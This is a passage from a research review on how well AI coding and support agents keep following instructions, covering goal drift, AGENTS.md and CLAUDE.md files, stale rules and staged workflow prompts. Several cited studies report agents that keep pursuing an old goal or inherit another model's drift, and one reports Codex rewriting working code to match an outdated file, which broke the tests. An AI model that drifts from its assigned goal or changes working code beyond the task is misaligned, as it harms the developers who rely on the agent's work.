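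Length alone can still do harm. On MMLU questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space cut the same Qwen model's accuracy from 59 to 36 percent. Liu tested fact retrieval rather than instruction following, and measured attention without changing it. Still, Liu's result fits Gamage's finding that neutral tool descriptions did less harm than relevant ones. Pages of unrelated tool output may weaken an instruction less than a few messages that conflict with it.

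### Imitation of the history

Language models learn by predicting how a text continues, so a history full of one kind of behaviour makes more of it likely. This can help a model keep following an instruction. A reply that begins in French, for example, tends to continue in French because the preceding words are French. When Xiang let small models write freely, a simple classifier could identify the prompt's language from the text 512 tokens later with over 80 percent accuracy, although it could no longer detect the prompt's details or genre.

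The same tendency can preserve errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a table that assigned a number to each word. At each turn the model received a word and had to add its value to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with made-up histories containing a chosen share of errors.

Length alone lowered accuracy, which was worse at turn 100 than at the start even when the history contained no errors. Accuracy fell further the more errors the history contained. Larger models were still affected by these errors, but models that reason in writing before they answer were not. The task was arithmetic, though, so a model could make mistakes while still following all its instructions.

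Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested how the two causes affect an agent's goals. Their agents managed a simulated stock portfolio. The system prompt told them to pursue profit first, then switch to their final goal of reducing emissions. Agents such as GPT-4o mini often failed to switch fully, and they did worse the longer the profit phase lasted.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared. In a second test, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of random replies. They concluded that imitation mattered more than distance, but called the second test "only suggestive evidence" because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

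The first test is also limited because its filler was one token repeated thousands of times, which is about as neutral as filler can be. Liu's results suggest that neutral filler takes little attention from other text. The test is therefore evidence against distance as the cause, but not against dilution by text that competes with the instruction.

### Agents that inherit drift

Newer models drift much less under pressure. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) used the same stock simulation with the goal of maximising profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging the agent to care about emissions. GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed essentially no drift over 30 steps, but GPT-4o-mini did drift.

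The researchers then gave the newer models a history in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal, and had them continue for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it fully. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

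Some of this drift may come from old holdings that the model hasn't sold. A model that takes over also inherits a portfolio of the wrong stocks, and its drift score stays above zero until it sells them. In a related test, several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones. Stating explicitly in the system prompt that the whole budget, including current holdings, should be used fixed the problem for GPT-5-mini but changed little for most of the others.

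The effect also depends on the task. When the agents were instructed to put insured patients first in a simulated emergency room, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably after inheriting a bad history.

In another of their experiments, which is directly relevant to assembled prompts, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal, left the history unchanged, and ran ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately, and the reasoning version of Claude usually switched too.

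The history in this test contained no mistakes, because the agent had been right to pursue profit under the old prompt. Software that swaps in new instructions at each stage of a task creates much the same situation. The test was harsher than a normal stage change because the stakeholders' messages now contained arguments against the new goal. Still, it shows that replacing the system prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will switch to the new goal.

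### Old context against a newer instruction

A related problem is state inertia, in which older context overrides newer context. Liao (2025), in *Overcoming State Inertia*, gives the example of a user who says they love spicy food and, ten turns later, that they have a stomach ache. A model with state inertia keeps recommending curry.

Liao attributes this partly to dilution, which affects recent text as well as old. One new sentence has to outweigh a long history that supports the previous state. Putting an instruction late in the input therefore doesn't ensure that the model follows it.

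Telling the model to prioritise the latest instruction didn't help. Another model judged Phi-3.5-mini with such a system prompt against the same model without it, and the prompted version won only 44 percent of comparisons. Liao's remedy lowers the attention scores of older turns, except for the system prompt, and trains the model to prefer up-to-date replies. At the standard setting, the score of text from 16 turns ago drops by one point, which cuts its weight relative to current text to about 37 percent of what it would otherwise be.

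The change to attention and the training each won 48 percent of comparisons on their own. Together they won 55 percent, or 59 percent when the reduction in attention also depended on how similar the new message was to earlier ones. The gains are modest and come from small models in ordinary chat, but they suggest that shifting attention isn't enough unless the model also learns how to handle conflicting information.

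### What each cause predicts for prompt design

Shortening the context can counter dilution more than repeating the prompt does. Under uniform attention, a 1,000-token prompt in a 100,000-token context receives 1 percent of the attention. Adding a second copy anywhere raises the combined share to about 2 percent, while cutting the context to 4,000 tokens raises the original copy's share to 25 percent. Restating an instruction late works better than this arithmetic implies if the model gives more weight to recent text, as trained models often do.

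If an instruction loses influence because the model imitates earlier turns, removing or correcting the bad turns is a better remedy than restating the rule, which should work less well when the history is full of violations. A long history of good behaviour should do little harm and may help. A new system prompt should have difficulty changing an established pattern.

| Change | Dilution predicts | Imitation predicts | Closest test |
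|---|---|---|---|
| Add neutral filler | Some loss, depending on how much attention the filler takes | Little change | Little drift in most agents (Arike and colleagues) |
| Add a history of bad behaviour | No more harm than other text that takes as much attention | Extra harm | Extra harm in several models (Menon and colleagues) |
| Restate the rule late | Better adherence | Less benefit after many violations | Large benefit after harmless conversation (Shen and colleagues) |
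| Rewrite the system prompt, keep the history | The new prompt is as diluted as the old one | Old behaviour continues | Two models kept the old goal (Menon and colleagues) |
| Correct errors in the history | Little change | Better results | Better arithmetic (Sinha and colleagues) |

The prediction about late restatement has the most direct support. In Shen's tests, restating the rule late in the conversation prevented most violations in nearly every model. The earlier conversation was harmless, so it contained no violations for the models to imitate. But the restatement also made clear that the rule still applied, so greater attention may not be the whole explanation.

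There is less evidence that cleaning up the conversation history restores adherence. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) reports that models often answer equally well when given much less of the conversation, and that errors and stylistic habits in their past replies can carry over into later ones. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) cites experiments by Huang and colleagues in which leaving out the model's earlier messages recovered much of the accuracy lost over several turns. Both findings concern answer quality, not adherence to a standing rule. Deleting messages also shortens the context, so an improvement could come from the shorter context or from the removal of the messages' content.

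A cleaner test would compare two copies of an agent that had started breaking a rule. One copy would have its rule-breaking steps replaced with compliant ones of the same length, while the other would keep those steps but get a fresh reminder of the rule. None of these studies ran that comparison, so developers have little evidence on whether to remind an agent that is already breaking a rule or to edit its history.

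## Fixed project briefs such as AGENTS.md files

The most familiar static prompt is a text file that developers keep in a repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. Coding agents read the file at the start of each session, so the team doesn't have to explain its conventions every time. Many agents look for AGENTS.md, while Anthropic's Claude Code looks for CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of over 60,000 public repositories with such a file.

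### How agents load the files

According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code collects the CLAUDE.md files from the directory where the user starts it and from every directory above. It joins them from the top down, so the model reads the most specific instructions last. A user's personal file, which applies to all their projects, comes before the project's own. Files in lower directories load only when the agent opens a file there, so the brief is not completely static.

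Codex does much the same with AGENTS.md. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex includes at most one file per directory and stops adding files once their combined size reaches 32 KiB, or roughly 5,000 words.

Claude Code delivers these instructions in a user message immediately after the system prompt, according to an Anthropic help page. Codex also puts them in a user message rather than the system prompt. An older Anthropic help page says that edits made to CLAUDE.md during a session take effect only in the next one.

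Anthropic describes the files as "context, not enforced configuration". The model can break any rule in them, so a developer who needs to block an action has to use a hook, a script that Claude Code runs before a tool call.

### What developers write in them

In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,303 of these files from 1,925 repositories. The median length was 485 words for Claude Code, 535 for GitHub Copilot and 336 for Codex. The researchers read a sample of 332 files and sorted their contents into 16 categories. About 76 percent covered testing, 71 percent coding details such as style, and 68 percent the project's architecture. Only about 15 percent mentioned security, and about as many mentioned performance.

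Between 59 and 67 percent of these files, depending on the agent, had changed in more than one commit (a saved set of changes). The revisions mostly add text, so old lines tend to stay. The median change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while median deletions were under 15 words for every agent. The researchers read 100 revisions by hand and found that 66 added instructions and at most 19 deleted them.

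### Size, position and contradictions

Anthropic recommends keeping each file under 200 lines, on the grounds that longer files reduce adherence. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) tested for that effect in a large experiment and didn't find it.

The experiment tested one rule in CLAUDE.md, which told the agent to begin the body of every new or modified function with the comment "// @tracked", supposedly for an internal audit. After each session, a program checked every function in the changed code for the comment. The experiment covered 1,650 Claude Code sessions and 16,050 functions. The 200 sessions without an instruction file produced 1,669 of these functions, and none had the comment, so agents evidently don't write it unless told to.

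Most sessions used Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a small web project, with five tasks ranging from a single status page to an analytics dashboard. McMillan varied the length of the file, the position of the rule, the number of files, and whether a second file contradicted the rule, and ran 50 sessions for each variant.

| What varied | Functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| Length of the file | 25 lines: 60.0%; 100 lines: 65.2%; 250 lines: 67.7%; 500 lines: 64.0% |
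| Position of the rule in a 250-line file | Line 2: 67.7%; line 63: 63.2%; line 128: 64.0%; line 187: 64.0%; line 250: 61.8% |
| Number of files | One: 67.7%; two: 68.2%; four: 61.7% |
| Contradicting rule in a second file | Absent: 63.7%; present: 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after McMillan corrected for the number of comparisons. That could mean there is no effect, or that the experiment was too small to detect one. A Bayes factor helps distinguish these possibilities. It is the probability of the data if there is an effect, divided by their probability if there is none, so a value well below 1 is evidence against an effect.

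The Bayes factor was 0.096 for length and 0.053 for contradiction, so the data were about 10 and 19 times as probable if these features had no effect as if they had one. The exact values depend on the effect size expected beforehand, but the data favoured no effect by at least four to one under every assumption McMillan tried. The length analysis tested for a steady trend, so it is weaker evidence against a more complicated pattern.

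There is no such support for the position of a rule or the number of files. McMillan writes that the data rule out effects above about six percentage points, but this looks like a mistake. Adherence was 5.9 points lower with the rule on the last line than on line 2, with a margin of error of about six points either way, so the real drop could be anywhere from nothing to about 12 points. The same problem applies to splitting the instructions across four files.

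The length result doesn't quite refute Anthropic's advice either. McMillan measured whether the agent followed one rule as the text around it grew. A longer file normally contains more rules, and the experiment didn't check whether the agent followed the others. Five hundred lines is also not very long, since some repositories have files ten times that size.

The contradicting rule allowed comments only above functions, never inside them. It was a general style rule, while the instruction it contradicted was specific and came with a reason, so a more evenly matched contradiction might have reduced adherence more.

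### Adherence as the agent writes more code

Adherence did fall within sessions. The odds of a function having the comment were 5.6 percent lower with each further function. At that rate, adherence of 80 percent (odds of 4 to 1) would fall to about 69 percent (odds of about 2.2 to 1) ten functions later.

The actual decline was less steady. The odds fell by about 17 percent per function on the dashboard task but showed no overall trend on a task that added a login system. On the main project, about two thirds of the Sonnet 4.6 sessions with an instruction file had at least one omission, and in half of those the first came by the fourth function. The agent still followed the rule some of the time after the first omission, marking 55 percent of the later functions.

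The kind of code also changed as a session went on. In the dashboard task, adherence in component files, which define parts of a page, fell from 98 percent in the first three functions to 14 percent from the sixteenth onwards. Files for whole pages and layouts kept a high rate throughout and made up a larger share late in sessions, so overall adherence appeared to recover. The kind of code could also explain some of the decline, if the agent writes the main functions first and small helpers later, and treats the helpers as exempt from marking.

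McMillan had not planned to test for the decline and noticed it in the data, so it needs replication. The effect was in the same direction with Opus 4.6 and on a second, larger project. The experiment can't distinguish between the causes of drift, such as dilution and imitation.

The task mattered more than anything about the file. Sonnet 4.6 marked 71 percent of functions when building the dashboard but only 45 percent when reworking an existing sidebar. The model also mattered. With the same file, Opus 4.6 marked 55 percent of functions and Sonnet 4.6 marked 68 percent. Opus 4.7 marked 82 percent when it wrote code at all, but it ran on a newer version of Claude Code that turned on extra reasoning by default.

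A trivial marker is easy to score, and an agent can't fail by misunderstanding it. But omitting it doesn't harm the code, so a model working on a real problem may be especially likely to skip it. An agent that omits a pointless comment a third of the time might still reliably ask before deleting a database. McMillan's absolute percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often agents follow important rules. The experiment also tested no prohibitions and no models from other companies.

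### Why following the file doesn't mean finishing more tasks

Gloaguen and colleagues tested whether instruction files help agents complete their work. They ran Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-5.1 mini in Codex, and Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code, a similar agent. The agents attempted 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real problems in popular Python projects, and 138 new tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written an instruction file. An agent succeeded if its code passed all the tests.

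| File | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | SWE-bench Lite | −0.5% | 0.87 | +20% |
| Written by a model | New tasks | −2% | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers | New tasks | +2.4% | 0.21 | Up to +19% |

None of the changes in success is statistically significant. However, agents did better on the new tasks with files written by developers than with files written by models (p = 0.038), which is a reason not to let an agent write its own brief.

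The files affected the agents' behavior. Agents used uv, a tool for installing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Some of that gap must come from the projects, because a file is more likely to mention uv if the project uses it. But agents also ran more tests and read more code when they had a file, and this extra work accounts for much of the cost.

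But it didn't fix more bugs. The tests check what the finished code does, so following the team's conventions on tools or naming doesn't necessarily raise the score. Project overviews, which are often included, also didn't help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs on three Python repositories. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3 percent of runs without a context file and 55.6 percent with the whole file in its system prompt. Codex with GPT-5.5 passed 58.8 and 56.9 percent, respectively. In a third condition, agents could look up pages of project notes, which made no measurable difference to correctness either.

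This is weak evidence on its own. The study used only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, and most were so easy or so hard that the agent always passed or always failed. Khatri estimates that the design would detect a 30-point effect only 57 percent of the time. Reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take 120 to 200 tasks.

Khatri's review of the near misses is more informative. It includes two mistakes that a page of project conventions would not prevent. In one, the agent had to refresh a login token before it expired, but wrote code that retried after a failure. In the other, it implemented the right optimisation but introduced a bug.

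The file could still change how an agent worked. One repository's file included a warning that the full test suite takes over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per run without the file and 2.44 times with it, but the comparison covered only four tasks, so the difference could be chance.

A file can also lower success if the agent follows it too readily. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four agents a 278-word rules file. Codex's score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent because it followed a rule that conflicted with the task. The other three agents' scores barely changed.

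### Rules that go against a model's habits

An agent can satisfy a rule without being influenced by it. If a file requires tests for new code and the model would have written them anyway, the developer can't tell from the tests whether the file had any effect. Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) tried to correct for this in *Harness-IF*.

They gave 12 models 60 coding jobs, each with several turns and 25 to 35 rules. The rules were spread over the system prompt, project files, user instructions, tool descriptions and skill descriptions. (A skill is a stored set of instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of job.) They scored each rule separately, but only if the job gave the agent a chance to follow or break it.

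The researchers ran tasks without the rule on nine models to find out what the models do by default. They then calculated a second score using only the rules that oppose these defaults.

| Model | All rules followed | Rules against defaults followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 77.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 71.9% |
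| GLM-5.1 | 78.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen-3.6-Max | 76.7% | 71.7% |
| Hy3 | 76.2% | 70.8% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76.1% | 70.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 75.4% | 69.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 73.6% | 67.7% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 73.6% | 66.1% |
| StepFun-3.5 | 72.1% | 66.2% |

Every model scored lower on rules that opposed its defaults than it did overall, by 5.8 points on average. This understates the difference, because those rules also make up just over half of the overall score. The models averaged 72 percent on them and must have averaged about 84 percent on the remaining rules, a gap of 12 points.

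The correction is imperfect because the researchers could recover labels for only 287 of the 642 rules in their library from the runs without rules. Other labels came from earlier curation or had no known origin. Rules that oppose a default may also be harder in other ways, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of the model's defaults.

The percentages are also rough. GPT-5.2 helped decide 87 percent of the verdicts, and a different judge model agreed with it on only 62 percent of a sample of 116. The gap between the two kinds of rule is more trustworthy than the percentages because it also appeared in every model on the verdicts that a program could decide alone, where it averaged 13 points.

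In Harness-IF, models failed 23.8 percent of the rules that required an action or set a minimum, and 20.8 percent of those that forbade something or set a maximum. This offers little support for the idea that models are especially likely to break prohibitions. Most failures were omissions, mainly because there were more requirements than prohibitions.

### Which instruction wins a conflict

In a separate pilot, Huang and colleagues put two conflicting rules in different places and recorded which one the model followed. They used four pairs of rules and nine older models, and swapped the positions so that neither rule had an advantage. From 916 runs, they ranked the five places, with 1 as the highest possible precedence:

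| Place | Average rank |
|---|---|
| System prompt | 2.22 |
| Project file | 2.22 |
| User instruction | 2.22 |
| Tool description | 3.78 |
| Skill description | 4.56 |

The user's instruction came last in the input but only tied for first, so models weren't simply following whatever they read most recently. The tie suggests that choosing between AGENTS.md and the system prompt matters less for developers than keeping important rules out of tool and skill descriptions. But four pairs of rules is a very small sample, and the overall order held for only six of the nine models individually.

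### When the file is out of date

The biggest weakness of fixed text is that it goes out of date as the project changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) gives two examples from large, active projects. Supabase, a database company, moved its dashboard to version 19 of a programming library, but for 13 days an instruction file still listed version 18. In Codex's own repository, AGENTS.md included an instruction for 24 days to update a document that no longer existed.

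Estimates of how common this is vary. Xu and Wu cite a study of 441 company repositories in which 73.8 percent of AI configuration files never changed after the first commit. In the survey by Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues, most files had later revisions, but that survey covered public projects. Even revised files can be inaccurate when developers mostly add lines. Another study that Xu and Wu cite found references to missing code in the instruction files of 23 percent of 356 public repositories.

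To see what agents do with such files, Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might require print for status messages while the code used a logging library. The file required each convention in some projects and the code used it in others, so a model's own preference couldn't explain the results. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project.

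The agents followed the file in 90.1 percent of their choices and the code in 4.2 percent. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80 runs, and in 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20.

Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the existing code when code and documentation disagree and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that followed the code rose to 91.4 percent, the rewriting stopped, and the tests passed in every run.

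They attribute the original behaviour to how the model receives the two texts. The file comes as an instruction and the code as tool output, which models learn to rank lower as a defence against malicious text. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment doesn't prove it, because the new sentence was a clear instruction about this exact conflict and would probably have worked whatever caused the original behaviour.

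The agents also weren't clearly wrong. A team might decide to replace print with logging and write the new rule in AGENTS.md before changing any code. The file would then conflict with every module, as in the experiment, but it would be correct. An agent given the extra sentence would keep writing print. Xu and Wu tested only projects where the file was outdated, so their fix suits teams whose code is more reliable than their documentation.

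A dynamically assembled prompt would have the same problem if its software retrieved the outdated rule from storage. To avoid this problem, the software would have to work out the convention from the current code.

### Turning the file into checks

Software outside the model can also check the rules. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a system that converts an instruction file into small programs. It splits the file into separate rules and uses a language model to rewrite each one to reflect the headings above it. For example, "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" becomes a rule about backend tests only. A coding agent then writes a check for each rule.

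ContextCov's checks depend on the type of rule. For a forbidden command, it places a small script in front of the real program to block the command and give the agent the reason. For style rules, it analyses the structure of the finished code. For rules about which parts of a project may depend on each other, it maps the dependencies. When a rule needs judgement, a language model reviews the code and issues a warning.

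Sharma tested ContextCov on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite, using GPT-5.2 in OpenCode. A language model had written the instruction files from each project's documentation and settings. With the instruction file alone, 67.0 percent of the agent's final code changes had no violations. With ContextCov and up to five rounds of correction, this rose to 88.3 percent. The agent also solved 57.3 percent of the tasks, up from 53.0 percent (p = 0.031), but took about 29 percent longer on average.

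The improvement in adherence is partly circular, because ContextCov's own checks produced the score and the agent with ContextCov had already been revising its code to satisfy them. When people reviewed a sample of violations that the checks had flagged in the projects' existing code, they found that only 82.8 percent were real. Claude Opus 4.5, acting as an independent critic, found no fault with 30.1 percent of the changes made with ContextCov and 29.2 percent of those made with the file alone. It may have been looking for different problems, but such a small difference is still a reason to doubt that adherence improved by 21 points in any broader sense.

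In a third condition, the critic reviewed the agent's work and gave feedback in place of the checks. Sharma reports that only 50.3 percent of these changes were free of violations, which would make the critic's feedback worse than none. That figure is suspect because the paper gives identical numbers, 151 clean changes out of 300 and an average of 1.01 violations, for the critic's own rating of the same work. One result may have been copied in place of the other.

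The evidence is strongest for rules about commands, because a script that blocks a command works whether or not the rule still affects the model's behavior. All the violations that remained with ContextCov were of code style rules, where the system can only report a problem after the agent has written the code.

Checks also give outdated rules more force. ContextCov deliberately interprets ambiguous rules strictly, so the rule "Use pnpm" blocks three other package installers throughout the project. Sharma argues this is useful because a wrongly blocked command prompts developers to correct the file. But an agent working unattended must keep following the bad rule until someone notices.

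## A new prompt for each step of a workflow

The dynamic agent in *Beyond IVR* sees only one stage of a procedure at a time, whereas an agent given a project brief gets every rule at once and has to work out which ones apply. Showing one stage at a time suits work with a known sequence of steps, such as customer support, where companies already write procedures for their human staff.

### How a procedure becomes a graph

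The study represents each support procedure as a graph. Each node is a stage of the work, and each edge is a permitted move to another stage. A node contains a description of the task, the steps in order, the tools the model may call, and the conditions for leaving. These conditions are short expressions that test the values tools return. Ordinary code evaluates them after each tool call, so the model doesn't choose the next stage.

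One of the graphs covers loan applications. A typical application goes roughly like this:

1. The model starts with the prompt for the initial review and one tool, which verifies identity. It asks for the applicant's ID and calls the tool.
2. The tool returns the status "valid". The code loads the prompt for the credit check, with tools for fetching a credit report and analysing the score.
3. After a financial assessment, the code loads the prompt for the risk assessment. The model calls a risk tool, which returns "acceptable" or "high".
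4. The code loads one prompt if the risk is acceptable and a different one if it is high.

Suppose the risk tool fails and returns an error. There is no risk level, so neither condition holds and the risk-assessment prompt stays in place. The model can tell the applicant about the problem, but it has no instructions or tools for deciding on the loan. A model with a static prompt has both, and the only safeguard against using them too early is an if-then statement in the prompt.

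### The JourneyBench comparison

The study's benchmark, JourneyBench, is the most direct test of this design against a static prompt. It has 703 conversations about loans, online shopping and telecommunications, with GPT-4o playing the customer. A language model drafted ten graphs, and five contact-centre workers reviewed them. The researchers used three of the four that every reviewer approved. In some conversations everything works, while in others a tool fails or the customer lacks information that the procedure requires.

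The agent scores zero for a conversation if it leaves out a tool call, adds an extra one or makes the calls in the wrong order. Otherwise, its score is the share of correct values among those it passed to the tools. For example, if a procedure needs four calls with five values in total, an agent that makes all four calls in order but gets one value wrong scores 0.8.

The table shows the average scores, with the static prompt first and the dynamic one second.

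| Model | Average of the three domains | Nothing goes wrong | A tool fails | Information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.564 → 0.717 | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.511 → 0.857 | 0.309 → 0.530 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 → 0.649 | 0.720 → 0.718 | 0.326 → 0.816 | 0.263 → 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.253 → 0.578 | 0.234 → 0.504 | 0.285 → 0.776 | 0.240 → 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.252 → 0.330 | 0.237 → 0.311 | 0.264 → 0.345 | 0.256 → 0.332 |

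Every model did better on average with the dynamic prompt, and GPT-4o-mini with a dynamic prompt did better than GPT-4o with a static one. The paper gives no margins of error, but with 703 conversations, gaps this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The two OpenAI models improved only in conversations where something went wrong. When nothing did, they followed the procedure equally well with either prompt, so including the whole procedure in the prompt did not by itself reduce adherence.

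The other two models don't fit that pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score more than doubled even when nothing went wrong, and Llama 3.3 improved by about 0.08 in every condition but still did badly. With the static prompt, both models scored about 0.25 whether or not anything went wrong, which suggests they had a more basic problem with the long prompt than handling errors.

### Better instructions or fewer tools

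Part of the improvement probably came from the restricted tools and the branching code, not from the wording of the prompts.

The results for failed tools are the clearest example. When a tool fails, the benchmark removes the later calls from the expected list, so an agent can get full marks by stopping. That is probably why GPT-4o-mini and Haiku, with dynamic prompts, scored higher when a tool failed than when everything worked. Many companies would want the agent to retry the failed tool, but that would apparently score zero because it adds a call.

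The dynamic agent could do little except stop. In one published transcript, the tool that verifies the customer fails, and the customer asks the agent to check for a local outage in the meantime. GPT-4o with the static prompt does so, which breaks the procedure. GPT-4o-mini with the dynamic prompt replies that it has no tool for this. Here, removing the tool was enough to produce the right behaviour, regardless of the prompt's wording. Such requests may be common in the test, because the simulated customer's instructions let it move on to the next task when an error prevents the agent from finishing the current one.

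The static prompt may also have been unusually hard to follow. Its template requires the conditions of one section to hold before the agent moves to the next, but also repeatedly instructs the agent to proceed if the user asks. These instructions conflict when a customer asks to skip ahead.

Removing tools helps less when the customer lacks required information, because the model still has the tool for the current stage and can call it with an invented value. GPT-4o scored only 0.530 with the dynamic prompt in these conversations. Some of the failures came from the simulated customer, which sometimes made up the information it was supposed to lack.

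JourneyBench doesn't include an agent that has the whole procedure but only the current stage's tools, or one that has the current stage's prompt but every tool. Adding both would make it a fairer test of the prompts. Experiments that vary only how the task state reaches the agent are better evidence on this question.

There are other reasons for caution. The models date from 2024, and the researchers work at Observe.AI, which uses the dynamic design to handle over 6,000 calls a day. The expected tool calls come from the same graph that directs the dynamic agent, so the agent's branching rules are guaranteed to be correct in the test. A company that turns its written policy into a graph may make mistakes, which the code would then enforce.

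An older study, *StateFlow* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), provides some evidence that changing the instructions can help by itself. The researchers gave a model separate instructions for exploring a database, writing a query, checking the result and recovering from an error. Code switched between these instructions, mostly by looking for particular text in the database's replies, and the full history stayed in the model's context. On 1,034 tasks, GPT-3.5 succeeded 63.7 percent of the time with the separate instructions, compared with 57.7 percent with a single prompt that the researchers had rewritten to follow a similar workflow. For GPT-4, the figures were 69.3 and 57.9 percent.

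Removing the error state lowered GPT-3.5's score by about five percentage points, so some of the benefit came from having specific instructions for failures. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the prompts, because the software also listed the database's tables automatically at the start. The experiment also measured whether the query was right rather than whether the model followed rules.

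### A newer model with the whole procedure

*In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks* (Dennis, Diamond et al., 2026) reports the opposite result with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers gave one agent the entire procedure in its system prompt. They gave the other the prompt for one node at a time, using LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents as graphs. Each agent had 200 conversations with a simulated customer on each of three procedures. Another copy of Claude scored the conversations from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or less for task success counted as a failure.

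| Procedure | Failures with the whole procedure | Failures with one node at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Travel booking (14 nodes) | 11.5% | 24.0% |
| Zoom technical support (14 nodes) | 0.5% | 9.0% |
| Insurance claims (55 nodes) | 5.0% | 17.0% |

A judge might give higher scores to text from its own model, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 rescore all 1,200 conversations. The agent with the whole procedure still did significantly better on task success, accuracy and consistency in all three domains, but its advantage in how natural it sounded mostly disappeared.

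The newer model may be one reason for the difference from JourneyBench, but the staged agents also worked differently. In the LangGraph agent, an extra model call chose the branch at each decision point, and Dennis and colleagues trace many of the failures to those choices. The agent skipped phases of an insurance claim or looped, and in one travel conversation it asked the same question three times. JourneyBench chooses branches in code, which can't misread a risk level as a model can. But code can only branch on values it can read, so a model is still needed to judge whether a traveller likes the options offered.

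A model can choose branches well in some conditions. In *Agent-S* (Kulkarni, 2025), a model read a whole support procedure and a record of the actions so far, then named the next step. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 97.8 percent of the time in a test with 1,221 steps, while GPT-3.5 did so 56.5 percent of the time. When a tool call failed, the model chose to repeat it, and when a seller gave an invalid product number, it asked for the number again. The routing model in the LangGraph agent based its choices on only the conversation and the conditions at the current node, which may have contributed to its errors.

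The paper's title overstates its findings. A judge that scores a conversation as a whole can miss a skipped check that comparing tool calls would catch, and the study doesn't compare the whole-procedure prompt with staged prompts whose branching is done in code. The study is still good evidence that splitting up a procedure can make a capable model worse at following it.

### Tracking the workflow from outside

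A developer can also leave the agent's prompt unchanged and have another component keep track of the procedure. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a second model, called the verifier, for this. Each time the customer writes, the verifier reads the conversation and finds the first step in the workflow graph that the agent hasn't completed. The harness stores that position and adds a message telling the agent what to do next. It also blocks any change to the customer's account that the workflow doesn't yet allow.

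The researchers tested the system with GPT-5.4 on τ²-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks. Averaged over three domains, the share of tasks that the agent completed in all four attempts rose from 42 to 62 percent. Most of the improvement was in telecommunications, where the share rose from 19 to 61 percent. In retail, it rose by less than two percentage points, which was not statistically significant. This difference makes sense because 54 percent of the telecommunications policy's requirements concern the order of steps, compared with under 5 percent in the other two domains.

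To find out which part of the system helped, Kang and colleagues removed one part at a time. These are the percentages of tasks completed in all four attempts, using 40-task subsets for retail and telecommunications:

| Version | Airline | Retail | Telecommunications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 46.0 | 57.5 | 25.0 |
| Graph in the agent's own prompt, no verifier | 48.0 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Verifier with the written policy, no graph | 52.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
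| Verifier with the graph | 62.0 | 72.5 | 67.5 |

The agent did much better only when something outside it tracked its place in the graph and told it the next step. Giving the agent the graph itself barely helped in two domains and hurt its performance in retail. A verifier without the graph didn't help much either, so the improvement didn't come just from having a second model check the work.

Two of the researchers also wrote rules for the order of events in the telecommunications tasks. With PolicyGuide, 56.2 percent of runs succeeded and followed every applicable rule, compared with 17.5 percent for the agent alone. These figures are more direct evidence about adherence than the success rates.

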